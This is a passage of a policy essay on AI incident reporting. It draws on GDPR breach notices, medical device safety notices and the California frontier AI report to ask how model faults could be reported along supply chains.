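The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires suppliers to warn their customers about data breaches. It distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 33(2), a processor that learns of a personal data breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is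 unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected.

Suppose an intruder steals job applications from the cloud host in the hiring case, and that the host, the platform and the hiring-tool company all handle them on the employer's behalf. If each takes two days to pass on the news, the employer hears on the sixth day. European data protection authorities generally start the 72-hour reporting deadline when the processor informs the controller, which here is the employer, so the employer should notify the authority by the ninth day. If the stolen files could expose the applicants to fraud, the employer should write to them too. The law therefore gets the warning from the cloud host to the people harmed, even though each company has contracts only with its neighbours in the chain.

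Article 33(2) of the GDPR has no exception for low-risk breaches, so the cloud host doesn't have to judge how much the loss of a CV might hurt someone. It passes the information to a company better placed to judge. The GDPR also requires a written contract at each step, and a processor needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor, so in principle every company in the chain knows whom to tell.

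Breach report statistics mostly count notices to authorities, so it is hard to know how quickly suppliers warn their customers. The phrase "without undue delay" is also open to interpretation. When Mixpanel was breached, it told OpenAI early that it was investigating but took 16 days to hand over the affected data.

The career-gap fault would not trigger any of these notices, because nobody stole, lost or exposed the applicants' data. Replacing "breach" with "change in the model" in these laws would not work either. A breach is a fairly distinct event, but every update changes a model's answers in thousands of small ways, and if a developer reported them all, the change that mattered would be hard to find. The developer may also fall outside the chain if it sells access to a model without handling the applications itself.

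### Medicines and devices: reports to makers, notices to users

In the US, reports of medical device incidents go both to the company that can investigate the fault and to the authority that can check on that company. When a device may have contributed to a death, hospitals must tell the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. The manufacturer must also report to the FDA, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily.

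Under EU law, a manufacturer that corrects a dangerous medical device already in use must send users a *field safety notice* that identifies the devices, explains the risk and lists the steps users should take. In the United States, FDA guidance says that a distributor that receives a recall notice should, where necessary, extend it to its own customers. The FDA can also require manufacturers of some implants to keep records that trace each device to a patient. The AI Act takes its pattern of 2-, 10- and 15-day reporting deadlines from EU device law, but its rules for general-purpose models have no equivalent of the field safety notice.

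In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of side effects from medicines and found that a median of 94% went unreported. At that rate, 1,000 side effects produce 60 reports. If news coverage raises the share reported to 12%, the authority receives 120 reports, and the medicine appears to have become twice as dangerous even though it hasn't changed. A well-publicised case could likewise increase the number of AI incident reports without any increase in incidents.

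A legal duty can produce many reports from manufacturers. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device makers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to. Doctors may need reassurance more than a deadline. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for a court case. The survey measured only what physicians said they would do, but the Danish and Dutch figures also suggest that reassurance increases reporting.

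Hospital data also show that a reporting system limited to serious harm would miss most incidents. In one study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Many high-risk industries routinely collect reports of such near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

### The California Report on benefits and costs

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) drew on this record to advise the state in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested in September 2024. They call incident reporting by its medical name, "adverse event reporting", and expect it to reveal harms that nobody predicted, prevent some expensive accidents, and help companies and government coordinate. They also expect it to cost less than other forms of regulation, because a company has to act only when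 an incident happens.

The last benefit depends on how many companies the law covers. Bommasani and colleagues also cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory US cyber-incident reports would cost billions of dollars over ten years. That scheme would apply to more than 300,000 organisations, whereas only a small number of companies train frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues think the scheme's benefits probably far exceed its costs because attacks are so expensive, but it had not yet produced results when they made that judgement.

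Some evidence suggests that compliance is low even when incident reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines. Reporting appears to work better when the reporters and the regulator both want to reduce the risk, or when people have an incentive to report, such as a safe harbour. The authority that receives the reports also needs enough staff to read them.

They advise starting with a short list of harms, widening it after studying the first reports, and combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. A short list keeps the authority from receiving more reports than it can handle, but it conflicts with the evidence on near misses, and the first version would probably leave out the career-gap fault.

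Bommasani and colleagues also suggest letting agencies share anonymous findings with other developers, and want a way to route outsiders' findings along the supply chain. If an image model readily produces synthetic child sexual abuse imagery, the companies upstream should search their training data for real abuse images, and the makers of downstream applications should check whether their products can produce similar images. The same channel could carry incident reports. SB 53, which California passed three months later, adopted the short list and the developer's duty to report, but it does not provide a way to route findings along the supply chain.

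### What carries over to foundation models

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls comparisons with aviation and clinical research imperfect, because AI capabilities change quickly and people disagree more about what to measure. The speed of change makes it harder to find patterns in incident reports. Suppose an authority needs 20 similar reports to recognise a pattern and receives two a week. With a medicine that stays the same for years, it would see the pattern after ten weeks. If an AI developer replaces its model every six weeks, the authority would have 12 reports about one version and eight about the next after the same ten weeks, and might miss the problem in both.

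AI incident reports therefore need a model version, just as device reports need a batch number. Safety notices like those used for devices also work well for AI models if they name the version and dates and tell recipients what to check. But a corrected fault in a model can return with a later update, which rarely happens with a repaired device. Recipients should therefore keep the test that revealed the fault and rerun it after each update.

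An AI model can have millions of users, so no office could read every report as carefully as NASA's analysts read pilots' accounts. The nuclear power industry offers a partial solution. National systems collect reports and send the International Atomic Energy Agency only those from which other countries can learn. System providers could filter complaints for developers in a similar way, but this can also remove evidence of a problem. If 40 system providers each receive five odd complaints, each may decide that its complaints aren't worth forwarding, while a developer that saw all 200 would investigate. Providers should at least tell developers how many complaints they receive, even when they don't share the details.

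The GDPR is the best example to follow for reaching people through intermediaries, as long as it is clear what triggers a notice, because vague triggers invite evasion. When US rules didn't specify which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some told the regulator that the problems weren't related to safety, and one later recalled its cars for the same problems. For AI models, a workable trigger might be the moment a developer confirms a fault in a released model and decides to correct it. The developer would then notify its direct customers, and each of them would pass the notice on without having to judge its importance. An amber label on the notice would settle in advance whether customers may share it.

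Aviation's confidentiality and immunity protections carry over to AI mainly for employees. Engineers who report a near miss to a neutral body need much the same protection as pilots, and the body can hide their names more easily than their company's. Serious incidents could still go to a regulator through a separate channel, as accidents do in aviation.

Medical device makers have a practical reason to send safety notices that applies less to developers of hosted AI models. A device maker often has to write to hospitals because it needs their help to repair or remove the device. The developer of a hosted model can replace it without help from the companies that build on it, so it would take a law or a contract to make the developer tell them that some of the model's earlier answers were wrong.
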